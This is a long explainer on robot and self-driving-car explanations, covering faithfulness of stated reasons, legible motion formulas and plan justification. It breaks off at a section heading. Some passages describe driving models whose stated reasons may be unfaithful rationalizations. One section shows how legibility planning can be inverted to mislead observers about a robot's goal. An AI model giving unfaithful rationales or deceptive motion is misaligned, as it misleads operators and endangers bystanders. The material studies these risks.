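# Explaining the Decisions of Robots and Self-Driving Cars to Bystanders and Operators

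## What does it mean for a robot to explain a decision?

A robot explains a decision when it gives people information from which they can work out what it is about to do, or why it did what it did. *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 32 papers on the subject and found many names for it, including transparency, expressivity and predictability. Its own definition is similar, requiring that an observer be able to infer how or why the agent behaves as it does from what it reveals of its inner workings. Researchers took up the problem in the late 1970s with programs such as MYCIN, which diagnosed infectious diseases and let users ask specific questions about its decisions. A doctor using MYCIN had time to read the answer, but a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car has only a second or two and did not choose to deal with the car.

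Suppose a self-driving car nears a crossing, outputs the sentence "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down", and slows. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) starts from this sentence and points out that it implies two claims. The first is that the pedestrian is a cause of the slowing, so the car would have kept its speed if nobody had been at the crossing and everything else had been the same. The second is that the stated reason contributed to the manoeuvre, so a different reason in the text would have led to different driving.

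An explanation can name the real cause of a decision even if its text didn't influence that decision, and the reverse is also possible. A car might brake because its cameras detected a pedestrian, while the sentence it generated about the pedestrian had no effect on the brakes. Or a model might write "pedestrian" at every crossing, whether or not anyone is there, and then brake because of what it wrote, so that a pedestrian's presence makes no difference.

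A car may detect a pedestrian but slow for some other reason. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) distinguishes between whether a driving model contains information about a hazard and whether that information affects the car's path. The paper cites earlier work in which planners barely changed their output when researchers badly corrupted the camera images, yet reacted strongly to changes in the car's own speed reading. A car with such a planner could slow at a crossing mainly because it was already slowing.

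A good match between a model's words and its driving also does not show that either promise holds. Manalu and colleagues note that the usual evaluations compare the text with reference answers and the path with a recorded drive, and that a model can do well on both when neither promise holds. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that the path of the model whose words agreed best with its driving did not depend on what the words meant.

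### Agents, policies and planners

A self-driving car, like a robot arm or a delivery robot, is an embodied agent, meaning a system that senses and acts in the physical world or in a simulation of it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) gives the usual formal description. At each time step, the agent receives an observation *o*, such as camera images and its own speed, and outputs an action *a*. For a car, the action is a short series of points along the road ahead. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions.

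A robot's decisions can come from a planner, a program that searches an explicit model of actions, effects and costs for a sequence that reaches a goal. They can also come from a learned policy, trained on data such as recordings of human drivers. With a planner, engineers can test whether a pedestrian affected the decision by deleting the pedestrian from the model, running the search again and seeing whether the plan changes. A learned policy usually has no such model to edit. Sakai and Nagai (2021) write in *Explainable Autonomous Robots* that an agent trained by reward, without a model of its environment, can explain only that its action should maximise the total reward, which is true of everything it does and so doesn't help anyone understand a particular action.

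Some learned policies, among them the vision-language-action models that a later section describes, produce text before they act. Writing *z* for the text, Foutter and colleagues express such a policy as

π(*a*, *z* | *o*) = π(*z* | *o*) · π(*a* | *z*, *o*)

In this equation, the model produces the text from the observation, then produces the action from the text and the observation together. The *o* at the far right means that the camera input can affect the action without going through the text, and the equation doesn't fix how much of the influence is direct and how much goes through the text. A model that ignored its own text completely would still satisfy the equation. The fact that the sentence came before the braking is therefore weak evidence that the sentence affected the braking.

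### Who asks, when, and through which channel

A bystander is someone near a robot or self-driving car who neither chose nor controls it, such as a pedestrian at a crossing. An operator directs the machine, supervises it or can take over from it. For a long time, designers served these two groups very unequally. Scholtz (2003), in *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions*, observed that robotics experts had developed most interfaces for other robotics experts, and proposed working out what information people need at each level of interaction.

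A pedestrian mostly wants to know what the machine will do next, while an operator wants to know why it stopped and whether to step in. The pedestrian also has some interest in causes, because a car that slows for a pedestrian will probably wait, but one that slows for a bend may speed up again when the pedestrian is halfway across.

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe a draft transparency standard for autonomous systems that divides audiences more finely, into users; the general public and bystanders; safety certifiers; accident investigators; and lawyers and expert witnesses. For users, the levels of transparency run from a manual, through an interactive simulation, to a function that answers "why did you just do that?" and one that answers "what would you do if…?". For bystanders, the levels start much lower, with a machine that people are unlikely to mistake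 for anything else, and go on to warnings and information about the data it records. Accident investigators get a data log, which at the higher levels must include the reasons for the robot's decisions. The draft also requires the information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the behaviour, so the crosswalk sentence would qualify only if the pedestrian had in fact influenced the decision.

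Time matters as much as audience. An explanation can come before the action, during it or afterwards, and the crossing looks different at each point:

| When | Pedestrian at the crossing | Operator of the car |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Will it stop? Early braking or a light on the car can answer. | What is it about to do, and must I act? A display or spoken alert can answer. |
| During | Is it waiting for me or for something else? | What is it waiting for? A display can mark the object. |
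| After | Seldom a chance to ask. | Why did it stop? Speech or text on request, or a log. |

The simplest way to time an explanation well is to let people ask for it. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) points out that people who can request an explanation receive one only when the behaviour puzzles them. This suits an operator whose car is stationary, but it does little for a pedestrian who is already stepping off the kerb.

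Explanations given before an action also differ from those given afterward because they can include a forecast. In "A pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down," the forecast is that the car will slow, and anyone watching can check it within moments. Seeing the car slow does not confirm the stated reason, because the car would look much the same if it had slowed for some other cause. Observers may still be more inclined to believe the reason, which they cannot verify, after seeing the forecast come true.

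In an earlier version of their review, Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2019) sorted the literature by channel into speech, text, movement and imagery (drawings or annotated pictures on a screen). Text was the most common, with 12 papers, followed by movement with ten. Robots can also use lights. Winfield and colleagues give the example of a hospital cleaning robot that uses lights and sounds to indicate what it is doing. To communicate through movement, a robot can make a gesture solely for that purpose, such as pointing at an object, or its designers can alter a motion it has to make anyway so that people can recognize its goal early (known as legible motion).

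### What a body changes

Much of the research on explaining AI developed around classifiers, which take one input and return one label, but robots make decisions in sequence. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, argue that methods built for single decisions miss what matters in a sequence. Such a method might show that the pixels around a pedestrian influenced a car's braking command, but not how braking serves the trip as a whole or what the car predicts will happen next. If the agent changes its plan midway, that change also needs explaining. Because explaining takes time, Baier and colleagues suggest treating it as another action that the agent can schedule well or badly.

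Sakai and Nagai illustrate the extra questions that a moving machine raises. A user asks a household robot for a cold fizzy drink, and it heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The user may ask what it is doing (fetching a drink from the pantry), how that will work (it will add ice) and why it went there ("Your younger brother drank it this morning"). They argue that people often don't need to ask each other the "what" question, because their similar bodies and shared background make the answer obvious, but that it comes up all the time with a robot. They add that a household robot normally has time to answer, whereas a team in a disaster may have none. A car is closer to the disaster case, because at 50 kilometres an hour it travels about 40 metres in the three seconds it takes to speak a sentence.

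A misleading explanation of a robot's decision is also more serious than one of a film recommendation, which wastes an evening. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that people who overestimate a robot may end up in physical contact they did not expect, while people who underestimate it only leave useful abilities unused.

Then there is the fact that people read a body whether or not anyone meant it to communicate. Pagliarani and colleagues describe how quickly and automatically people infer a robot's abilities and role from its appearance. They also point out that a hesitation may reflect caution, yielding, replanning or plain failure, and an onlooker has no easy way of telling which. Deliberate signals can go wrong too. The researchers behind *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) put a robot that needed help on a university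 campus and interviewed 21 passers-by who had looked at it and walked on. Nine had not realised that it needed assistance. Two took the waving of its flagpole for a greeting, and three heard its beep as a call for attention or a warning not to bump into it. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a signal which is clear to its designer can carry a quite different meaning on the pavement. (Wallkötter and colleagues, oddly enough, had found no papers at all on beeps and other wordless sounds.)

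### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between plausible and faithful explanations, and most later work on stated reasons depends on this distinction. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the process that produced the decision. The paper is about language software, but the same definitions apply to a car braking at a crossing. "A pedestrian is entering the crosswalk" is a highly plausible reason for braking, but it is faithful only to the extent that detecting the pedestrian led the car to brake.

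Asking people whether an explanation is good measures only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges cannot assess faithfulness, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Comparing the car's reasons with reasons written by human drivers also measures only plausibility. A car that accurately reports a bad reason for braking would score lower than one that invents a respectable reason.

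A rationalization is a plausible reason produced without access to, or influence on, the decision it explains. Checking that an explanation is consistent with the scene and the action does not rule out rationalization. Foutter and colleagues show that if the action really is computed through each step of the text, then the scene, text and action must all agree. But a model can also produce text that fits the scene and the manoeuvre at every step while computing the manoeuvre another way. They also distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves performance. Producing text might help a model drive better even if the text poorly explains why it braked.

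Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a critic can always find a case where it departs from the real process. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input. The car's explanations, for example, might be reliable at marked crossings in daylight but much less so at night.

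### Trust, reliance and the decision to take over

Trust is a person's attitude towards the agent. Reliance is what the person does because of that trust, such as following the agent's advice or not taking the wheel. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the agent can do, and overtrust is trust that exceeds it. Pagliarani and colleagues distinguish all of these from trustworthiness, which is a property of the machine and its design.

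Trust and reliance need separate names because one can change without the other. Pagliarani and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated a plainly malfunctioning home robot as less reliable and trustworthy but still did what it asked, including things that they could not undo or that exposed private information. They also take two finer measures of trust from Lee and See's work on automation. Resolution is whether trust tracks differences in ability, so that people trust a robot whose grasp succeeds 90% of the time more than one that succeeds 60% of the time. Specificity is whether people limit their trust to the function that earned it. An operator's trust lacks specificity if watching a car keep its lane for an hour leads them to expect it to stop for pedestrians.

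Suppose that operator is at the crossing, has a moment to decide whether to brake by hand, and estimates the probability that the car will fail to stop as *p*. Taking over carries some expected harm, since an abrupt intervention can itself cause an accident, but a collision would be far worse. The operator should take over when *p* times the harm of a collision exceeds the expected harm of taking over. An explanation helps if it moves *p* closer to the truth, which requires the car to output the crosswalk sentence more often when it is going to stop than when it is not. If the car instead outputs the sentence whenever a pedestrian is in view, whether or not it is going to stop, the sentence carries no information about braking and *p* should not change. But the sentence is convincing, so the operator lowers *p* and waits. Without an explanation, the operator would have relied on the road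 ahead and the car's record, and might have braked in time.

A false explanation can also cause harm later. If a car stops because of a painted line but its explanation cites a pedestrian, the operator concludes that the car brakes for people and relies on that the next time someone crosses where there is no line.

Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending together with its explanation and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" in this situation. The argument depends on that belief, since an operator who regards a robot's explanation as decoration is only slightly distracted by it. Sakai and Nagai suggest that few people start out with that view, because people commonly assume that robots do not lie.

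Jacovi and Goldberg themselves raise the objection that an unfaithful explanation can still help users. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. The highlighting reflects nothing about how the system decides, yet users do better with it because sensible-looking explanations go with correct answers. A car's unfaithful explanations could help an operator in the same way if they tended to be convincing when the car was about to drive well. But that benefit lasts only as long as the correlation does, and an operator can't tell from the explanation that it has broken down. This is most likely to happen in an unfamiliar scene with little training data behind it, such as Foutter and colleagues' example of a fallen tree across a lane, which is also where an operator is most likely to need to take over.

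## How can a robot's movement show what it is about to do?

A robot's path is more closely tied to its decision than its words are, because the path is part of what the robot does. If an arm swings wide to the right of a table, people watching can usually rule out the objects on the left, whatever the robot's screen displays. Legible motion makes use of this, but it only shows people what will happen next. They can see that the arm is reaching for the right-hand bottle, but not why it is reaching for that one.

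*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Predictable motion matches what an observer expects when they already know the robot's goal. Legible motion lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. Predictable motion is not always legible, although roboticists had usually assumed it was. When two bottles stand side by side, for example, people expect a direct reach to either one, but the two direct reaches look almost the same at first. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares predictable motion to the scrawl people expect in a diary, and legible motion to the more careful handwriting people use when somebody else has to read it.

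### The two formulas

Both scores rest on a model of the observer. Psychologists have found that people, including infants, interpret behaviour as aimed at a goal and expect the actor to pursue that goal efficiently. The model expresses efficiency as a cost *C*, a number attached to each path *ξ*, such as its length. The observer expects the cheapest path to the known goal and finds other paths exponentially less likely as their cost rises:

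Predictability(*ξ*) = exp(−*C*[*ξ*])

Legibility requires the opposite inference, from the path to the goal. Suppose the robot started at *S* and has reached *Q*. For each possible goal *G*, the observer compares the cost of going to *G* by way of the path so far with the cost of going there directly. If *V*<sub>G</sub>(*X*) is the lowest possible cost of getting from *X* to *G*, and P(*G*) is how likely the observer thought *G* was beforehand, then

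P(*G* | path so far) = (1/*Z*) · P(*G*) · exp(−*C*[path so far] − *V*<sub>G</sub>(*Q*)) / exp(−*V*<sub>G</sub>(*S*))

where *Z* makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. A goal becomes less probable if the path so far would be a detour on the way to it. The formula is Bayes' rule with one shortcut. An exact calculation would add up every path the robot might still take to *G*, and the shortcut uses only the cheapest.

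The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal, *G*\*, over the whole motion:

Legibility(*ξ*) = ∫ P(*G*\* | path up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

The weight *f*(*t*) is larger early in the motion. A typical choice is *T* − *t*, where *T* is the duration of the motion, so a path scores higher the earlier it reveals the goal.

Suppose a robot hand starts at (0, 0) and is reaching for an object at (1, 4), with another object at (−1, 4). Cost is path length, and the observer initially considers both objects equally likely targets. Each object is 4.12 units from the start. After the hand moves 2 units straight towards the right-hand object, it is 2.12 units from that object and 2.54 units from the left-hand one. Going to the left-hand object from there would make the whole path 4.54 units long, 0.42 more than the direct route, while the path to the right-hand object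 is still direct. The formula therefore gives the right-hand object a probability of 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.42</sup>), or about 0.60.

If the hand instead spends its first 2 units going to (1.2, 1.6), further to the right than it needs to, it is then 2.41 units from the right-hand object and 3.26 from the other. The probability of the right-hand object rises to about 0.70. The complete path is 4.41 units, about 7% longer than the direct one, and its predictability score is about a quarter lower. After one unit, the probability is already higher on the bent path (0.59) than on the direct one (0.54), and this difference counts more in the weighting because it comes early.

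To generate legible motion, the planner starts with the most efficient path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise its legibility score. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that this produces exaggeration, a standard principle of animation, although nobody programmed it in. The robot needs to exaggerate more when objects are closer together. With three objects in a row, however, the most legible path to the middle one is the direct path, because any bend would suggest one of its neighbours.

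### How much exaggeration people can read

In the first experiment on these formulas, 432 people recruited online watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects that were close together. Some participants imagined and drew the path they expected, then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa report that the direct path matched expectations better, by 0.8 points on average. People scored higher on a combined measure of speed and accuracy when they watched the legible path (6.75 against 5.73, where random guessing would give 2.5). Both differences were statistically significant but small, each explaining about 2% of the variation.

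HERB was an exception, in that people found its legible path at least as close to their expectations as the direct one. The researchers asked five new people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and each described a different path. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would push against the other object as a prop. The formula relies on a single cost function that describes what observers expect, and there may not be one for an unfamiliar machine.

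The second experiment tested how far exaggeration can go. Without a limit, the optimisation may never stop: in a two-object scene with a cost based on squared speed, the legibility score keeps rising as the path swings wider. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) therefore optimised the path within a limit *β* on its cost. They recruited 320 people to watch a dot follow one of seven paths, labelled *β* = 0 (the direct path), 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. People recognised the goal better as *β* rose to 40, but raising it further brought no gain. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, performance did not drop significantly even at 320.

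That result hid a split in how people responded to the wildest path, since most either answered almost at once or waited until the end. A follow-up showed 90 people only the first half of a path and asked for a guess and a confidence rating. Confidence, with wrong guesses counted against it, was higher at *β* = 40 than at 0 or 320. At 320, people were also much more inclined to think that the dot was heading for neither object. The formula cannot represent that possibility because it divides all the probability among its listed goals. The limit of 40 applies only to that scene and cost function, so a designer would have to find it again for another robot.

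*Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan's 2015 doctoral thesis, describes a later study in which people shared a workspace with a physical robot instead of watching videos. Collaboration went better with legible motion than with predictable motion, and worst with functional motion, which only has to reach the goal without hitting anything. The improvement from functional to predictable motion was larger than the improvement from predictable to legible motion, so much of the benefit came from no longer surprising people. Participants also trusted the legible robot more and thought it more capable, although the experiment changed only how it moved.

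### Passing a robot in a corridor

Unlike a person watching a robot arm, who can stand still, a pedestrian has to keep walking and get past the robot. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) argues that pedestrians seldom need to know a robot's final destination, but do need to know on which side it will pass them. In a corridor, a robot that tries to make its destination legible drives straight ahead, because the direct path to one end could not be mistaken for a path to the other.

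The researchers had 45 people walk up and down a corridor they had built, 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long, placing stickers at each end while a wheeled robot came towards them at 0.33 metres per second. Each person met five versions of the robot. The first signalled its destination. The second signalled a passing side chosen at random beforehand, and the third predicted which side the person would take and signalled the other. The fourth used a method called Social Momentum, which reinforced whichever way of passing was already emerging from the person's and the robot's movements. The fifth avoided collisions without signalling.

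| What the robot signalled | Rated competence (1–9) | Time from settled clearance to closest point | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging side (Social Momentum) | 5.75 | 1.63 s | 0.23 |
| Side adapted to the person | 5.66 | 1.16 s | 0.19 |
| Fixed, random side | 5.05 | 1.22 s | 0.18 |
| Nothing | 5.05 | 0.28 s | 0.14 |
| Destination | 4.62 | 0.08 s | 0.09 |

The third column gives how long before their closest point the robot and the person settled on courses that would take them past each other at least 0.8 metres apart. The robot that signalled its destination did no better than the one that signalled nothing. People complained that it "ignored my location", and they changed speed more abruptly around it than around any version that signalled a side.

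It is less clear how much of the improvement came from communication. The two adaptive versions also gave way to the person, which people would probably appreciate even if they had inferred nothing from the robot's path. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the two effects are hard to separate. Their best evidence for signalling itself comes from the version that chose its side at random. In about half of its encounters it went against the side most people favoured, yet people settled into a clear pass almost a second earlier than with no signal. But this measure also improves when the robot moves aside, whether or not the person has understood why. People's answers also did not differ significantly between versions when the researchers asked them directly whether they could tell quickly and accurately where the robot wanted to go.

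Pedestrians are often looking at their phones. The observer model can represent this by dividing every cost by a number *λ*, which is higher for a less attentive observer. In the example with two objects, setting *λ* to 2 lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.55 for the direct path and from 0.70 to 0.60 for the exaggerated path. The inattentive observer therefore learns about as much from the exaggerated path as an attentive one learns from the direct path.

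Goyal and colleagues expected legible motion to help more when people were distracted. They had another 45 people walk the corridor while listening to recorded passages and answering questions about them on a phone. They found no evidence that distraction changed the effect of legible motion in either direction. Legible motion still improved how distracted people moved. They were on course for a clear pass 2.35 seconds before the closest point with Social Momentum, compared with 0.81 seconds with no signal. Their ratings of the robots no longer differed, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the effect. The comparison between attentive and distracted walkers is somewhat weak because the researchers reused the first study's participants as the attentive group instead of assigning people at random.

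The robot also moved at less than a third of the participants' walking speed, which gave everyone plenty of time. A pedestrian facing a car has far less time. By the same reasoning, the car should show whether it will yield, since its destination hardly matters to someone crossing.

### When the observer is also at the controls

Some operators share control with the robot. For example, someone with a motor impairment may steer a robot arm with a joystick while the robot helps. To help, the robot has to infer which object the person wants. If a tissue and a cup lie in roughly the same direction, an efficient movement towards either one looks the same, so the person cannot tell which object the robot has inferred or whether it is safe to let go of the joystick.

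Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, used legible motion to show which object the robot had inferred the person was going for. At each moment, the robot scores a set of possible movements by how close each brings the arm to that object and by how legible it is. The legibility term is the logarithm of the ratio of how likely a person going for that object would be to make the movement to how likely a person going for the most easily confused alternative would be to make it. Because the robot scores only the next step and not the whole path, it can repeat the calculation many times a second while the person steers.

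In a simulation with 20 people, the researchers paused each trial halfway and asked which object the robot had inferred. Participants answered correctly in 54% of trials with ordinary assistance, 96% with moderate legibility and 99% with strong legibility. They found the strong setting more intuitive than the moderate one but did not rate the collaboration higher, and some called the robot overly assertive. With a real arm and 15 people, legible assistance reduced the effort people put into the joystick by 27%, but tasks took 12% longer (11.1 seconds against 9.9).

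Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot confidently infers the wrong object. Legible motion would make the mistake easier to see. But their system gives the robot a larger share of control as its confidence rises and it nears the object, so the operator would have a harder time correcting the robot.

Legible motion looks less promising as a way to help people supervise a robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each watch a robot arm place coloured shapes in matching holes 64 times, and push the arm towards the correct hole when they thought it was going wrong. Without correction, the robot would have succeeded in either 25% or 75% of the trials, and its motion was predictable, legible or deliberately illegible. Legibility did not significantly affect how accurately people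 judged when a correction was necessary.

The robot's competence did affect how people corrected it, but in the opposite direction from the one the researchers expected. People failed to correct 11% of the weak robot's mistakes but only 3% of the strong robot's, and they interrupted the strong robot more often when it was about to succeed (10% against 2%). Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Legible motion also had a small drawback. Greater physical effort usually went with more precise corrections, but this link was weaker when the weak robot moved legibly than when it moved predictably.

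Timing is one likely reason the two studies disagree. Wang's participants intervened late, when the weak robot had only about 4% of its legible path left and the strong one 16%. By then almost any path would have revealed the robot's target, so participants did not use the early clues. The study also had only ten people in each condition, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Still, showing a goal early helps operators only if they act on it early, as someone holding a joystick has good reason to do.

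### Building legibility into learned policies

The planners described so far optimise a path against an explicit formula. Many newer robots instead learn to move from demonstrations, often with a diffusion policy, a model that starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a usable movement remains. Such a policy reproduces the mix of direct and roundabout paths in its training data, so researchers have to steer the noise removal to make the movement legible. An earlier method, Legibility Diffuser, does this by pulling the path away from the wrong object, but it exaggerates the movement even when this is unnecessary.

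In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) made the amount of exaggeration adjustable. They generated many different curved paths and scored each with a simplified legibility formula, in which a goal becomes more probable as the robot's hand gets closer to it relative to the alternatives. They ranked the paths and labelled them from −1 (most ambiguous) through 0 (most predictable) to 1 (most legible). One diffusion model learned to produce a path for any requested label, and another learned to turn that path into robot actions. In simulated reaching tasks, the legibility of the motion rose smoothly with the label.

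*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses between legible and efficient motion based on whether other objects are near the robot's route. The system adds two small networks to a frozen, trained diffusion policy. One network was trained on the most legible fifth of 200 demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth. Before the robot moves, the system checks whether another object lies inside an ellipse drawn around its route. If one does, the legibility network steers the motion, and otherwise the efficiency network does. On a score from roughly 0 to 1 that combines legibility and efficiency, the system reached 0.74 and 0.76 in two tasks with well-separated objects, compared with 0.43 and 0.32 for Legibility Diffuser. With objects close together, it scored slightly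 lower than Legibility Diffuser, at 0.58 and 0.59 against 0.61 and 0.62.

That score gives more weight to legibility when objects are close together and to efficiency when they are far apart. The system follows the same rule, so it was likely to score well. The legibility part of the score also measures only how far the robot stays from the wrong object. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues ran the system on a real arm, but neither they nor Shi and colleagues tested whether people could infer the goal sooner.

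### Clutter, viewpoint and wrong models of the observer

A good legibility score does not guarantee that people will understand the motion. In *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) compared ten such scores with human guesses. Each of 640 people watched one of eight arm motions, first a quarter of it, then half, three quarters and the whole, and guessed each time which object the robot would pick up. The correlations between the scores and the guesses were mostly around 0.5 in size. Some had the wrong sign, because those scores penalised long paths while people guessed better the more of a path they had seen. The scores might have performed better if the researchers had tuned them to the task.

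In a second test, 102 people saw a simulated arm from one of three angles, and the angle changed how often they guessed correctly. Only two of the ten scores accounted for viewing angle. In the worked example, someone standing at the side of the table, looking across it from right to left, would see the hand move forward but hardly notice it swing to the right, so they would learn almost nothing from the extra 7% of path length. The original score of Dragan and colleagues correlated negatively with people's guesses because it rated the straighter of the two motions as more legible, while people found the other one clearer. With just two motions, however, this was a single wrong ranking.

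Clutter also makes it harder to tell what a robot is reaching for. In *Through the Clutter* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2024), 40 people watched two-armed Baxter robots reach for objects, either among five in a row or among 20 crowded together. Their guesses were significantly further from the true object in the crowded scene with both legible planners tested. With more objects there are more ways to be wrong, so some of this decline would happen with any motion. The researchers' own planner, which treats the target as attracting the hand and everything else as repelling it, beat an established one in clutter but not in the simple scene. Several participants found its sharp turns confusing, though, and many asked for straight lines, which are a form of predictable motion.

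The assumed cost can also be wrong for the person watching, as the five people's different ideas about HERB showed. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest learning the cost from demonstrations by the observer, or letting people get used to how the robot moves. Their early results on familiarisation were mixed, with severe limitations for less natural motions. The scale of the cost matters too. In the worked example, the formula gives the right-hand object a probability of only 0.88 when the hand has already reached it, though anyone watching would be more certain than that. Multiplying the cost by a constant would correct that figure but also change all the earlier ones.

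### Motion that misleads

A robot that can calculate what an observer will infer can also choose a path that misleads the observer. The only change to the mathematics is to minimise the probability the observer assigns to the true goal instead of maximising it. Dragan lists deception among the extensions of the method.

In the worked example, suppose the hand is going for the left-hand object but misleads the observer by first moving to (1.2, 1.6). The observer then gives the right-hand object a probability of 0.70, and the hand travels 5.26 units, about 27% more than the direct path. To hide its goal instead, the hand can go straight up the middle to (0, 2) before turning. The observer then considers both objects equally likely, and the path is less than 3% longer than the direct one. In this scene, hiding the goal adds less than half as much distance as making it reasonably clear.

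Researchers already design robot motion that deliberately hides the robot's goal. The illegible arm in the study by Wang and colleagues first moved towards targets that it was not going to visit. Shi and colleagues suggest that robots might benefit from ambiguity in adversarial settings, and their model generates ambiguous motion when a user requests a label of −1. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) uses the standard legibility formula and observer model in a planner that can make motion legible or illegible when several observers are watching.

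A robot can also mislead people by accident. The original formula assumes a fixed goal, but a robot in a crowd may head clearly to the left and then have to change course. People who had correctly read its first movements would then be more wrong about where it was going than people who had not noticed them. This is more dangerous with a car than with a robot arm at a table, because a pedestrian who steps out when the car seems to be yielding is already in the road when they discover the mistake.

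## How can a planner justify the plan it chose?

Legible motion can show people that a delivery robot is taking a longer route, but not why the shorter one was worse. If a planner chose the route, the robot can explain this, because a planner uses an explicit model that engineers can edit and search again.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, describe a typical planning model, which lists the facts that are true at the start, the facts that must be true at the end (the goal) and the actions the robot can take. Each action has a cost, preconditions that must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Their example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. In its model, "arm tucked" and "torso lowered" are preconditions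 of moving, and being in a new place is an effect. The cost of a plan is the sum of its actions' costs, and a plan is optimal if no other plan has a lower cost.

A planner's model describes what the robot can do, and a search algorithm chooses the actions. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, cite a maxim that such models should contain "axioms, not advice". People can therefore argue about whether a door is locked or how long a drive takes without understanding the algorithm. A record of the search would be less useful to them, because many planners choose actions by estimating how far each one leaves the robot from the goal, and as Fox and colleagues point out, "because it got me closer to the goal" doesn't answer anyone's question.

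### Why this and not that?

Sometimes people who ask why a robot did something only need to see the link between two steps. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to keep the supply within limits in the evening, when the load would be too heavy to make the change. More often people have an alternative in mind, and "why did you do A?" means "why didn't you do B, as I would have?" Researchers call this a contrastive question.

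To explain why it didn't make the choice a person suggests, the system follows its plan up to the disputed step, makes the person's choice instead, plans again from there and compares the costs of the two plans. However, the new plan may undo the person's choice, for example by sending the robot down the suggested corridor and straight back. Engineers can forbid a return to the earlier state, but the planner might still rejoin the original plan a few steps later. In that case, the system can compare the costs of the two stretches where the plans differ.

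Fox and colleagues work through an example with two rovers that have to send back data on a rock, data on some soil and a photograph. The first plan takes 53 time units, and Rover 0 handles only the rock. To answer a user who asks why Rover 1 didn't take the rock sample, they remove rock sampling from Rover 0's options and run the planner again. In the new plan, Rover 1 does everything and the mission takes 63 units, so the answer is that the alternative takes 10 units longer.

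The user may still wonder why Rover 1 does so much of the work. When the researchers required at least one action from Rover 0, the planner added a pointless drive to the 63-unit plan. When they required Rover 0 to achieve one of the goals without sampling the rock, it found no plan. The reason was that Rover 0 could not reach the soil and only Rover 1 carried the right camera. The researchers found this in the problem specification, not in the planner's output. Forcing the alternative shows its drawbacks, but a person may need to ask several questions, or consult an expert, to find the cause.

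The answer also depends on how thorough the second search is. Many planners return a workable plan without proving that it is the best one, and Fox and colleagues note that planners are typically poor at proving that no plan exists. In such cases, the robot can honestly claim only that it found nothing better. The comparison also depends on the measure used to score the plans. If a user cares about energy rather than time, both plans need to be scored again on energy, which a separate checking program can do.

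The same model can explain a change of plan. In another of Fox and colleagues' examples, an underwater vehicle was 215 time units into an inspection when it detected that two points on its map were not connected. Its monitoring software kept a list of the facts the plan depended on, including that connection, which the vehicle was due to use at time 401. An operator could therefore see which fact had changed and which later step it ruled out.

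### Doing what people expect

According to Baier and colleagues, comparing the chosen plan with alternatives is one of the more popular approaches in recent research on explaining planners. But comparing two plans in the robot's model helps only if the person accepts that model. For example, a user who believes the short corridor is open will not understand why the long one scored better. Chakraborti and colleagues use the term "soliloquy" for an explanation that ignores the difference between the robot's model and the user's.

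A robot can reduce the need for explanation by doing what the observer expects. A plan is explicable if, given how the observer understands the task, it is nearly as good as the best plan the observer could think of. This is the whole-task equivalent of predictable motion. However, the robot may have to accept a longer or riskier plan to meet the observer's expectations. Sometimes no explicable plan exists, such as when the observer expects the robot to use a corridor that has collapsed.

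### Correcting the observer's picture

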